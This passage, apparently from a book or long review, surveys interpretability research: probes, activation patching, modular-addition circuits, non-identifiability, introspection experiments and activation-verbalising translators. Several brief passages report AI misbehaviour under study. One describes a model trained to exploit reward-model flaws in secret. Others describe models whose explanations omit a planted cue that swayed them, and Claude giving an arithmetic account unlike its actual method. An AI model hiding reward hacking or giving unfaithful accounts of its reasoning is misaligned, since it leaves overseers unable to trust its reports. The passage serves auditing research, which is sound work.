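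### A patchy model or none?

Some philosophers and researchers take this evidence as support for a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello network as a compelling case of a system that tracks a changing world, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* also says it has an internal model of the game. On this view, a network can have a world model despite errors and local rules, since climate models contain plenty of both. Vafa and colleagues are more inclined to think that people have mistaken good prediction for a world model.

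Neither reading fits every case. Researchers can read and edit the board state inside the Othello network trained on random games, and the network treats different move sequences that reach the same position alike, so calling this a world model seems fair. The taxi network trained on shortest routes seems to have learned routes more than streets. The two taxi networks at the extremes of the table had similar designs and near-perfect scores on legal turns, and only tests away from their usual routes revealed a difference between them. A claim about a world model should therefore specify which part of the world the network represents and how the network uses that representation. For example, researchers can test the claim that a network represents the current board and uses it to choose legal moves.

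Much of the 2026 work on this question in language models concerns the difference between having a representation and using it. In some experiments, researchers invent a hidden network of points, label each point with an ordinary word, and show a model the sequences of words produced by moving from point to point. The model's activations come to mirror the network's layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, still struggle to use the layout to predict the next word or solve a new task. Leading reasoning models had some limited success, perhaps because they could write out the steps. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, published seven months later, reports that a few worked examples can get models to use such a layout. Some of the earlier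 failures may therefore have come from how researchers posed the task.

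## Can interventions show which mechanism a network uses?

A probe may find a game board or a map in a network's activations even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output, as Li and colleagues did when they edited the board inside the Othello network. The same method can test more detailed claims about the steps a network takes to reach its answer.

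### Three ways to change a part

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher thinks it adds x and y first, stores the total in a component H, and then adds z. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, H should hold 3 and the network should output 6.

In an ablation, the researcher removes H's contribution. Setting H to zero changes the answer to 3. Researchers often set a component to its average over many inputs instead, because the rest of the network may never normally receive a zero from it. If the average is 10, the answer becomes 13. Either change shows that H matters, but the answer would also change if H held only x, so an ablation can't show what H does.

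In activation patching, the researcher copies the value of H from another run into the first. When the other run's inputs are 4, 5 and 6, H holds 9, and copying that 9 into the first run makes the network answer 9 + 3 = 12. If H held only x, the copied value would be 4 and the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the explanation and compares the results. The explanation takes the total of x and y from the second input and z from the first, and predicts 12. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and calculates

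interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps where the network's answer matches the prediction / all swaps tested

If 930 of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 93%. This score needs a baseline, because some swaps can match by luck even when the explanation is wrong. If H held only x and the inputs were random digits, 10% of swaps would still match because y happened to be the same in both inputs. For a network that answers yes or no, a wrong explanation could easily score 50%.

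A linear probe can read out the total of x and y even if the network stores them separately and never adds them, because the probe can do the addition itself. This is one reason that changing part of a network's internal activity gives stronger evidence of its mechanism than reading that part. Swapping in activity from another run creates a combination that neither run contained, and the network's answer shows how the later steps respond to it.

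However, a swap can also succeed when the part doesn't hold the total. If the researcher swaps a part that holds x and y separately, the network again answers 12, although it hasn't added them at that point. A high score therefore shows only that the part carries information that determines the total and that later steps use it.

### A network that adds by rotation

One of the most thorough explanations of a network is of one that does modular addition, the clock-face addition that Sharkey and colleagues describe. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add this way with 113 numbers, so that 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training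 data, when it began to get nearly all of them right too. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number a into an angle w × a, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. On an ordinary clock, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Together they make 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry,

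cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching rule for sines. It then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k. The five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

Some of the evidence for this account came from inspecting the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency (one value of k), and the scoring formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Such regularity is unlikely to be due to chance, but a network using a different method might also produce it.

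The researchers then replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with values from the formulas. The network's loss (a measure of its error) rose by only 3%, and its accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. According to the account, the output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.7 expected from guessing.

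The replacement test is more demanding than the deletions, because the formulas had to supply values that the rest of the network could use.

### Checking every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions, called axioms, for accepting an explanation like this one. Researchers first need a way to translate activations into the explanation's terms and back. They then run the network and the explanation on the same inputs and count how often each condition fails.

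| Question | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network's internal state match the explanation's? | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Does the answer stay the same when the explanation's steps replace the network's? | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The last column matters because errors can build up across steps. If each of ten steps is right for 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right for only about 60% of inputs (0.95¹⁰). Nanda and colleagues had tested individual steps but not the whole chain.

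The rotation account met the conditions almost perfectly, with an estimated failure rate of at most 0.03%, but this result depended on what counted as a match. For the step that combines the two angles, Palumbo and colleagues treated internal states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, practically every input failed. Ignoring differences that have no effect is reasonable, but it makes the check on internal states more like another check on the output.

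Their other example shows why that matters. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with five variables can be true, which it did with 99.76% accuracy. They propose that the network first lists the formula's clauses, then tries combinations of true and false values for the variables, with 34 neurons responding to different combinations. They described these neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron fires if any combination on its list makes the formula true. The complicated version also allows some combinations to suppress firing.

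The simple version got the neurons' states wrong for about 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the complicated one. But when the researchers put each version into the network, the simple one changed the final answer for only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the complicated one. Someone who looked only at outputs would have preferred the worse description of the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of interchange-intervention accuracy, which doesn't directly compare internal states.

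### The clock and the pizza

A well-tested explanation of one network may not apply to a similar one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add with 59 numbers. They concluded that a standard transformer used the rotation method, which they call the Clock, but that one with constant attention used another method, the Pizza. (Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and making it constant stops it from responding to the input.)

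The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore work out the answer from the line, much as one might identify a slice of pizza. The score becomes

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the lines meet. The network with constant attention did have this weakness. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which might have convinced a researcher who had never thought of the Pizza.

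The method a network learned depended on its width and the strength of its attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, while others used lines or more complicated curves.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction. They re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, along with hundreds of new ones, and studied all neurons of the same frequency together. In both published networks, the input to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that one abstract algorithm covers the different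 designs.

If they are right, part of the original rotation account is wrong, because the neurons receive sums of waves, while the Clock requires products. The ablations could easily have missed this, since they mainly tested the neurons' outputs, and both methods produce waves that depend on a + b. The two published networks differed on other measures, so the dispute is partly about how different two mechanisms must be to count as two algorithms. The broader claim, that these networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies, has held up much better than the claim about how they combine two angles.

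Networks that use the same method still differ in details such as their frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's final frequencies to its random starting values.

### Backups and dormant pathways

Language models are harder to explain than networks that only add. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave the bag to". They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and heads called "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

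When the researchers removed the main name movers, backup heads became active and performed part of the same function. In an invented example, a main head adds 3 points to the correct name's score. After its removal, a backup head that had contributed nothing adds 2. The score falls by only 1 point, so the ablation makes the main head look a third as important as it is. It is also unclear whether the backup head belongs in the circuit, since it contributes little unless main heads are removed.

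The result also depends on how researchers remove the other parts. *Case Study*, an online assessment of this circuit, reports that the 26 heads alone preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct name when the researchers set everything else to its average. With other kinds of ablation, the figure fell below 50%. *Case Study* also notes that nobody had systematically tested whether removing the circuit harms unrelated tasks, so the heads might contribute to those tasks too.

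Patching can mislead in the opposite way, by making an unused part look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can change the output as if it had changed a particular feature, when it has instead activated a dormant pathway.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose a network has two internal numbers, u and v. The first is 1 for sentences about France and −1 for sentences about Japan, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, though later layers would answer "Paris" if it rose to 1. A researcher patches the direction that combines u and v equally, copying its value from a French sentence into a Japanese one. The state changes as follows:

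(u, v) = (−1, 0) → (0, 1)

The network now answers "Paris", but it doesn't normally use this route, because v never changes on ordinary text. The researcher may wrongly conclude that this direction is where the network stores the country. Patching u and v separately can expose the mistake. Patching u alone would have no effect, and neither would patching v alone, because v is 0 in both sentences. Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need additional evidence before they credit an effect to the part they patched, though they don't reject patching itself.

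### When several explanations fit

Suppose two components of a network each signal when a photo contains a dog, and the network outputs "dog" if either does. The network still gives all the right answers if a researcher deletes either component and keeps the other, so two researchers could publish different circuits with perfect scores. Méloux and co-workers reported in 2025 that many incompatible circuits can account for a single behaviour, and *Case Study* cites their work as a reason to doubt that the 26 heads are the only circuit that fits.

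This is non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit all the available data equally well. The same problem affected the models of the river valley and the lobster's stomach rhythm. Researchers can do more about it in a network, because they can run almost any experiment on it. Deleting each dog detector separately, and then both together, would show that either one is enough.

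More experiments don't help, though, if the researcher can adjust the mapping between network and explanation to fit any result. Suppose a rival explanation of the network that adds x and y first is that it adds y and z first. To test the rival, we keep x = 1 from the first input and take y + z = 11 from the second, so the rival predicts 12. No component of the network holds y + z. But if the network's internal state keeps even a faint trace of each number, every input produces a distinct state, and a very flexible mapping can work like a lookup table. It selects the state for an input with x = 1 and y + z = 11, such as 1, 5 and 6, and writes that whole state into the network. The network then outputs 12, so the false explanation passes the test.

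In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved the much more general result that flexible enough mappings can fit almost any algorithm to any network. With such mappings, perfect interchange-intervention accuracy is no evidence for an algorithm, because rival algorithms could get the same score, making the likelihood ratio 1.

One remedy is to restrict the mapping. For the addition network, for example, Palumbo and colleagues used linear mappings, which are far less able to act as a lookup table. But a correct explanation will fail this test if the network doesn't store the relevant information in a linear form. Researchers can reduce the risk of a false success by fitting the same kind of mapping to rival explanations and to a random network. They should also report how flexible the mapping was, since the score means little without that.

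### A planted cue and a scrambled control

Experiments on language models face several of these problems at once. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a model that explains its answer draws on what caused the answer or makes up a plausible story afterwards. To create a known cause, Eftekharizadeh picked a wrong option in each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence saying that an expert had concluded it was correct.

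In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned it. The cue could still have influenced the explanations without appearing in them, so Eftekharizadeh tried three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether a few components accounted for most of the cue's effect on the explanation. The top 24 of 476 components initially had 2.4 times the effect of a matched random set. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the preset minimum of 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread.

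Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation 0.194 of the way towards what a different cue would have produced, but activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on which option the cue had named. The effect came mainly from a misalignment between the two texts. Once Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the cues was indistinguishable from zero.

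In the main test, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the activations that encoded which option the cue had named, then either erased the model's activity along such a direction or replaced it with the value it would have had under a different cue. The table gives the largest clear effect on the first word of the explanation, as a share of the effect of changing the cue itself.

| Model | Rise in the cued wrong answer | Explanations mentioning the cue | R² for reading the cue | Effect of the edit |
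|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% | 0.94 | None detected |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.4% | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.4% | 0.94 | 0.05% |

The result for Llama-3.2-3B shows how much the choice of control matters. Erasing the cue direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar geometry in all three repetitions. But Eftekharizadeh also used the same procedure to fit directions after scrambling the labels for which option each cue had named. Erasing these directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the fitting procedure rather than the cue's identity. Even the full effect was only about 1/350 of the effect of changing the cue.

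The paper acknowledges that the scrambled control is flawed because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. The control therefore differs from the real direction in more than the cue's identity. It is still a stricter test than a random direction, much as a partly trained sparse autoencoder is a stricter baseline than a random one.

Eftekharizadeh later tested Llama-3.2-1B under the same rules, and it partly passed. Replacing the activity along the cue direction had a small but clear effect, and doing the same along scrambled directions produced only 16 to 23% of that effect. Erasing the cue direction had no clear effect.

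The pass has two other possible explanations. One is edit size, since the edits along the cue direction were nearly three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and about twelve times as large as those along the random ones. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, scrambled edits of equal size would have reproduced roughly half the effect, which is about the limit Eftekharizadeh had set for passing. The other is a mismatch between the cue and the answer. The answer stayed fixed when the cue changed, so a new cue both named a different option and conflicted with the answer the model was explaining. Either change could have produced the effect.

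Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish that the explanations draw on the cue. The tests could have missed a real influence because each edit changed one direction at one position, in an early layer chosen because the cue was easy to read there. The model may use the cue elsewhere or in a non-linear form. The results are stronger evidence about the methods, since the cue was about as readable in Llama-3.2-1B as in Llama-3.2-3B but changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often.

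### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation is also better supported if it predicts what a network will do on inputs that nobody used to find the explanation. The Pizza account came close to doing this. It implied that pairs of nearly opposite numbers would cause errors, and they did once the network had only one circle.

Nanda and colleagues used their account to follow how grokking happens. They measured how well the network performed with only its five key frequencies and how well it performed without them. Both measures began to change after about 1,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low until after about 9,400. The network had therefore been building the general method long before that accuracy rose. But the researchers knew which frequencies to follow only because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they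 could not have predicted when accuracy would jump.

A more useful method would work on a model whose future behaviour nobody knows. Two studies from 2025 report progress towards this. Huang and co-workers used internal circuits to identify generalisation, and Li and co-workers used attention patterns. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues cite both studies in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) and have set up a competition to test the idea on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and have to predict whether the model will still succeed after specified changes, such as new numbers.

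In the organisers' first attempts, on a sample of problems and one model with eight billion weights, a probe predicted the outcome with 58% accuracy, give or take 7.5 points, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%, give or take about 10 points. Confidence can indicate that a model is likely to fail without showing how it solves the problem, so even a winning entry might predict behaviour well and leave the mechanism unknown.

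## Can descriptions of internal activity in plain words be trusted?

Testing an explanation by intervention takes a lot of work for each behaviour. It is much quicker to ask a language model how it reached an answer, or to have a second model translate the first one's activations into English. Both methods produce fluent accounts that anyone can read. But language models write plausible text whether or not they have the relevant facts, so an account can sound right even when the activations contributed little to it.

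### What Claude reports about its own arithmetic

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They used a substitute network, trained to imitate Claude but built from parts that are easier to interpret. They found two main paths. One estimates the total as "near 92". The other handles only the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for a total ending in 5. Together, the paths give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

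The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and Claude's training text presumably contains many explanations like it. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating such text, but it learned to do sums by a separate process, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match its methods. It would probably have given the same explanation whatever method it used, so the explanation is almost no evidence about the method.

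The traced account has better support. The last-digit feature is also active when Claude predicts the publication year in a journal citation, which it can work out by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

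Even so, Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that such features belong to the substitute network, so the trace describes Claude only as well as the substitute imitates it. Other models may also add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark study three mid-sized models and propose that they place numbers on a helix and add with a version of the Clock method, which, like the method traced in Claude, doesn't resemble carrying the 1.

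### Asking a model about a concept that researchers put there

A model that gets its arithmetic wrong may still be able to report on its internal state at times. To test this fairly, researchers need to know what the state is, which they can ensure by creating it themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes experiments of this kind.

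Lindsey recorded Claude's activations as it was about to answer a request to talk about a certain word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The resulting vector represents the concept. Lindsey added this vector to Claude's activations during another conversation, in which Claude was told that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if Claude said yes, named the concept, wrote coherently, and reported the injection before using the word. Without the last condition, Claude could have detected the injection by reading its own output.

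At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it gave no false alarms in 100 trials. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so the likelihood ratio for a successful report is at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7. A denial is much less informative because most injections went unreported. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

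Lindsey tested whether the injection made Claude more likely to say yes in general by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no. Claude didn't say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether Claude was saying yes to have an excuse to mention the concept, using a prompt that let it talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. Claude still succeeded in 18% of trials. Random vectors led Claude to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger.

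Later work gives more support to models' ability to detect an injected concept than to their ability to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". "Apple" was also one of the most frequent false alarms from a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. A report of an injected apple may therefore combine real detection of an injected concept with a guess about which concept it was.

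*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant, which suggests that detection depends largely on the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Researchers can also train the skill directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with seven billion weights that learned to name injected concepts that were not used in its training.

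These experiments involve a strong, artificial disturbance and a prompt that tells the model to expect one. When Lindsey asked Claude only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Claude also added details that nobody can check, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". Noticing a disturbance is a different task from explaining how one got an answer, so success at noticing doesn't make the schoolbook account of addition any more believable.

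### How researchers train a translator

The alternative is to train a second model to describe the first one's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the target, the model they want to study.

To train an activation oracle, researchers run the target model on a text whose properties they know, such as a film review, and save its activations. They then give a copy of the model a few placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as whether the review is positive. The copy never receives the review. Instead, the researchers add the saved activations to the copy's own activations at the placeholder symbols, and adjust the copy until it tends to answer correctly. After about a million examples, they can ask it new questions about new activations.

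This method needs examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by training two copies of the target together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. The training goes as follows:

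1. Claude writes summaries of many texts. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the target's activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of a new activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation, and the program measures its squared distance from the original.
4. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the errors further.

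The last three steps repeat many times. The researchers measure success by

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

This was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. The formula doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The descriptions stay in ordinary English because the verbaliser starts from Claude's summaries and training penalises it for drifting too far from them.

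### Why a false description can score well

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction of an activation from its description shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that the description is correct. Similarly, you can find a guest at a party from the description "the man drinking champagne" even if his glass contains sparkling water.

One text in Anthropic's tests was about Korean historical records, and the verbaliser's description falsely claimed that the text mentioned a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Because the claim was close to the subject, it could still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims generally worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Broad themes were right more often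 than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

Other results also show that a description can identify an activation without fully describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool by Slava Chalnev. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

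*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a harsher test, in which some translators started with implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Training to reconstruct activations raised their share of plausible descriptions from 0.08% to 0.7%. The same training lowered the share from 21% to 7.6% in translators that started with plausible descriptions. This suggests that the truth in the descriptions comes largely from the starting summaries, though the result may not apply to better translators, since those tested were poor to begin with.

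*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem in Qwen3-8B, an open model. All its measures of usefulness improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating old books and identifying methods of solving maths problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague, so Bazzani and Mossing added this reward only in a short final phase, which made the checkable claims considerably more accurate.

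Interventions give some evidence that the descriptions can correctly identify things that affect the model's output. After Claude Opus 4.6 read a line of verse ending in "grab it", the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then completed the rhyme in line with the edit, mostly with "mouse" or "house". But the edit may have only made those words more likely, without changing any plan for the rhyme.

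A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, and the resulting change in activations made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random change did. They conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change might have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the altered activity affects the choice, but that activity could be described as something other than a belief.

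### Did the answer come from the activations?

A translator can answer correctly without learning anything specific to the target, by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from that, or by using knowledge it already has. If the prompt mentions the United States and the question is about currency, either method is enough to produce "dollar".

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared translators with a model that saw only the prompt and the question. On six kinds of factual question, a trained translator for Llama 3 and the text-only model both averaged 64%. For another model, Ministral, the translator averaged 61% and the text-only model 68%. Those tests therefore couldn't show that translators reveal anything beyond the prompt.

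The researchers then taught target models facts about fictional people, and gave them prompts containing a person's name but not the facts. In one set of facts, the details fitted the names, so a name might hint at a country. In another, they shuffled the facts, and in a third they invented everything, including the countries. The table shows how often each method gave the right country for Llama 3.

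| Facts the target had learned | Text-only model | Trained translator |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fitted the names | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled facts | 2% | 3% |
| Invented facts | 0% | 0% |

The 72% is less impressive once the hints are removed. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the translator's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. In another test, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the translator but not to the target. The target's activations couldn't have supplied these facts, so a faithful translator would have had nothing to report. This translator's answers still matched the invented facts on between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the topic, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

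Karvonen and colleagues got better results with their own version of the shuffled test. On open models, their oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The oracles had not learned these facts, so some of the information probably came from the activations. Most answers were still wrong, and the oracles often answered even when they had little information.

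The result of a text-only comparison also depends on how capable the model reading the text is. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out a writer's age or native language, or when a book was written. It nearly always did better with translated activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, however, did much better with the text alone. The translations therefore brought out information that Qwen couldn't easily state, but a stronger model could find much of it in the text.

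### A control that separates reading from guessing

A better control keeps the text the same and changes only the target model. Researchers can make several copies of a model, teach each one a different, randomly chosen secret, and run the same text through all of them. They then use the same question and the same translator for every copy, and the translator must not have learned the secrets. If the translator's answers come only from the text or its own knowledge, they won't depend on which secret a copy was taught.

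With 20 copies and 20 secret words, such a translator can average at most

1/20 = 5%

however cleverly it guesses, because its chances of naming each of the 20 words can't add up to more than 100%. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and their oracle named the word 21% of the time. As long as the models received the same prompts, guessing can't explain that score.

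*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct version of this control. The same text, run through three models with different secret words, produced three different answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly has every model process the same neutral reply, so the words can't give the secret away. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that translators usually still work on lightly retrained copies of the model they were trained on, so researchers don't have to train a new translator that might learn the secret.

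One of Anthropic's striking results lacks this control. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also taught it to exploit those flaws secretly. The translator sometimes named the study. Its own training text never mentioned the study, but the translator started as a copy of the altered model and so inherited the knowledge. Translators trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring programs, which suggests that the activations mattered too. The source of the answer may not matter to an auditor who only wants to discover what a model has learned, but it matters for a claim about a particular activation.

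A translator's failure to find information also needs a control. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle had to report whether a model was going to recommend walking or driving. Given the same activations each time, it was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and 11 when offered the two options. Even the best result is weak, because random guessing would get 11 or more right about one time in ten. Before concluding that information is absent, researchers need to show that the same question can elicit it from activations known to contain it.

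Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that when oracles were asked how sure they were, the confidence figures they wrote down carried no useful signal. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was a better guide, and scoring each candidate answer directly was better still when researchers could list the candidates. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct text from the activation before a separate model answers the question. This prevents the question from prompting the first model to invent a suitable reading, though the reconstruction may still be wrong.

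Current tools can therefore pass the same-text control for planted secrets, though not reliably. They do worse when researchers want to know why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether activation tools help predict which prompt edits will change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. For the edits that changed behaviour, descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

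Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the translator helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better translator won't solve the problem, and researchers will have to rerun the model without the hint.

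## When would an established mechanism amount to understanding?

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented the proof along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such systems are therefore clearly competent, but it is less clear what evidence about their internal activity could add. If researchers showed beyond reasonable doubt how one of these models reaches its answers, whether it would follow that the model understands mathematics would depend on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

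### Is good performance enough?

The judge in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game sees only the answers, so the philosopher Ned Block regards the game as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) comes close to a behaviourist view of language. It argues that if a model uses language well enough to pass Turing's test but doesn't conform to a linguist's theory of syntax, the theory is at fault. On a purely behavioural view, a model that performs well enough understands, and finding its mechanism would only tell us how it does so.

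Block's objection, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), uses an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would sound like an ordinary person, but it only looks things up. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

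Nobody could build this machine. Even with a vocabulary of 100 words and conversations of 1,000 words, there would be 100¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it would lack intelligence, then intelligence can't consist of conversation alone.

Some philosophers accept the unwelcome consequence. Block describes their reply to a similar case, in which a close friend turns out to be controlled by a crowd of tiny people following rules. They say the friend is still intelligent, because internal differences are irrelevant if they don't affect actual or possible behaviour. One could also reply that the machine's fault does show in its behaviour, since it can't respond in the sixty-first minute.

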